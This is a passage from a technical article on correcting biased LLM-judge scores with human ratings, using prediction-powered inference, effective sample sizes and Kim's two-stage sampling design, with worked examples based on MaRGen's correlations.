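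Arawjo simulated many biased judges and found that higher agreement with people often made false findings more likely. On rating scales from 1 to 5, the risk peaked when weighted kappa or the absolute-agreement ICC was between 0.80 and 0.90, which many researchers would call excellent. The risk returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99. This is probably because random errors widen the uncertainty around each system's average, which hides a small bias. When a judge makes few random errors, the averages are precise and the same bias looks statistically significant. For yes-or-no judgements, higher kappa reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce false findings about 37% of the time.

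Arawjo also gives an example in which six models scored 860 real student essays on four topics. On a random subset, the models' average score had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with trained raters' scores. The models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). The models overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06.

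A bias can also hide a real improvement. In one of Arawjo's simulated examples, a new prompt made a system's writing better but shorter, and the judge gave higher scores to longer writing. The judge's scores showed no difference between the prompts, although their ICC with the human ratings was 0.83. After correction, the new prompt was ahead by 1.43 points out of 25.

### Correcting the judge's average

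The correction is called *prediction-powered inference*. The judge scores every report, people rate a random subset, and the judge's average error on that subset is subtracted from its overall average. With *N* reports in total, *n* of them rated by people, and $H_i$ for the human rating of report *i*, the corrected mean is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{rated}} (J_i - H_i)$$

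Here is an invented comparison of two systems, with 1,000 reports from each and 50 of those rated by people.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean, all 1,000 reports | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Judge's mean, the 50 rated reports | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Human mean, the same 50 reports | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Judge's average error | +1.2 | +1.7 |
| Corrected mean | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The judge scored B half a point higher than A, but it overrated B by half a point more than it overrated A, so the corrected means are equal. They differ slightly from the plain human means because, going by the judge's scores, the 50 rated reports seem to have been a little better than average for A and a little worse for B.

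The interval around a corrected mean has to account for the uncertainty in the correction. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the 95% margin for each system is about ±0.34, and nearly all of it comes from having only 50 human ratings. Subtracting 1.2 points and then treating all 1,000 scores as human ratings would give a margin of about ±0.06, which is far too narrow.

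This simple version can do worse than ignoring the judge. If the judge's scores and the human ratings are equally spread out, the variance of the judge's errors is 2(1 − *r*) times that of the human ratings. That is 0.8 at a correlation of 0.6, but more than 1 at any correlation below 0.5. The refined version that Arawjo uses therefore gives the judge a weight *λ* between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{H}_{\text{rated}} - \lambda\,(\bar{J}_{\text{rated}} - \bar{J}_{\text{all}})$$

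A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 gives the plain human mean. When the human ratings and model scores have equal spreads, the best weight is about *r*, which reduces the variance to 1 − *r*² times its value with human ratings alone.

The method relies on people rating a random sample of each system's reports. If they rate only the shortest reports, or the ones the judge scored highest, the average error on those reports may not apply to the rest. The sample must also leave out any reports used to tune the judge. Any bias in the human ratings remains in the corrected mean. The method corrects only averages, so it doesn't help to choose between two reports.

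### How many human ratings the judge saves

The benefit is easiest to express as an *effective sample size*, the number of human ratings that would give the same precision without the judge:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 - r^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

Suppose people rate 20 of 1,000 reports, the judge scores all 1,000, and the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the human ratings. Using both sets of scores estimates the average human rating as precisely as 20 / (1 − 0.36 × 0.98), or about 31, human ratings would alone. The judge's 1,000 scores therefore add as much precision as about 11 more human ratings.

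Kim's two-stage design collects the same kind of data but starts from the other end. The team first works out how many human ratings it would need without a judge, $n^*$, and then calculates how many it needs with one:

$$n = \frac{n^*(1-r^2)}{1 - r^2\,n^*/N}$$

This is the same relation solved for *n*. The table applies both formulas to MaRGen's correlations, with 1,000 reports.

| Correlation | 20 human ratings count as | Human ratings needed to match 100 |
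|---|---|---|
| 0.21 (bottom of the interval) | 21 | 96 |
| 0.30 (individual scoring) | 22 | 92 |
| 0.60 (pairwise scoring) | 31 | 66 |
| 0.82 (top of the interval) | 60 | 35 |

Pairwise scoring looks much better in this table, but comparing every pair among 1,000 reports takes 499,500 comparisons. Individual scoring takes only 1,000 requests, but the scores are worth just two extra human ratings. A team could instead have the judge compare each report with a small fixed set, and check the correlation again for that method.

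If a study would need $n^*$ human ratings without the judge, it still needs at least $n^*(1-r^2)$ with it, however many reports the judge scores. Here $r$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings. In Kim's example, $n^*$ is 200 and $r^2$ is 0.7, so the minimum is 60 human ratings. The study needs 65 if the judge scores 2,000 items.

Arawjo recommends using a judge this way only if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 (an *r* of about 0.63). At that level, adding the judge's scores is roughly equivalent to having 1.5 times as many human ratings. Below 0.2 (an *r* of about 0.45), the judge isn't worth using. Kim is more optimistic and points out that even a modest correlation saves some human ratings. This is true in theory, but a small study has to estimate the judge's weight from a few ratings, and in Arawjo's simulations, having to do so removed nearly all the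 benefit in the worst cases at 0.2. MaRGen's squared correlation is 0.36, just below the recommended level, but its interval is 0.05 to 0.68, so the judge might be useless for this purpose or very helpful.

Arawjo's minimum of 15 human ratings, preferably 30, applies to each system separately. Kim warns that if a pilot study overestimates the correlation, too few human ratings will be collected, and suggests planning with a deliberately low estimate of it.

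People's time can also go where the judge is weakest. Kim's design gives each item *i* a known chance $\pi_i$ of a human rating, and weights the judge's errors to allow for it:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[J_i + \frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i}(H_i - J_i)\right]$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 if people rated the item and 0 if they didn't. With equal chances for all items, this is the simple correction above. In one of Kim's examples, a study needs the precision of 200 human ratings and has 500 items of each of two types, with squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.3. The cheapest plan uses 33 human ratings of the first type and 61 of the second, 94 in total. Equal chances would require about 101, so the saving is real but small, and estimating a separate correlation for each type takes extra ratings in the pilot.

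Correcting the judge's scores with human ratings would have added little precision to MaRGen's comparison of reports with and without the consultants' examples, because there were only 50 reports of each kind. At a correlation of 0.6, combining human ratings of 30 reports of each kind with the judge's scores would be about as precise as human ratings of 35 alone. It would be simpler to have people rate all 100 reports, which would take each reader about 50 hours. The judge becomes more useful if the team generates a thousand reports of each kind, at about a dollar each, but even then 30 human ratings of each kind combined with the judge's scores would be only about as precise as 46 human ratings alone.
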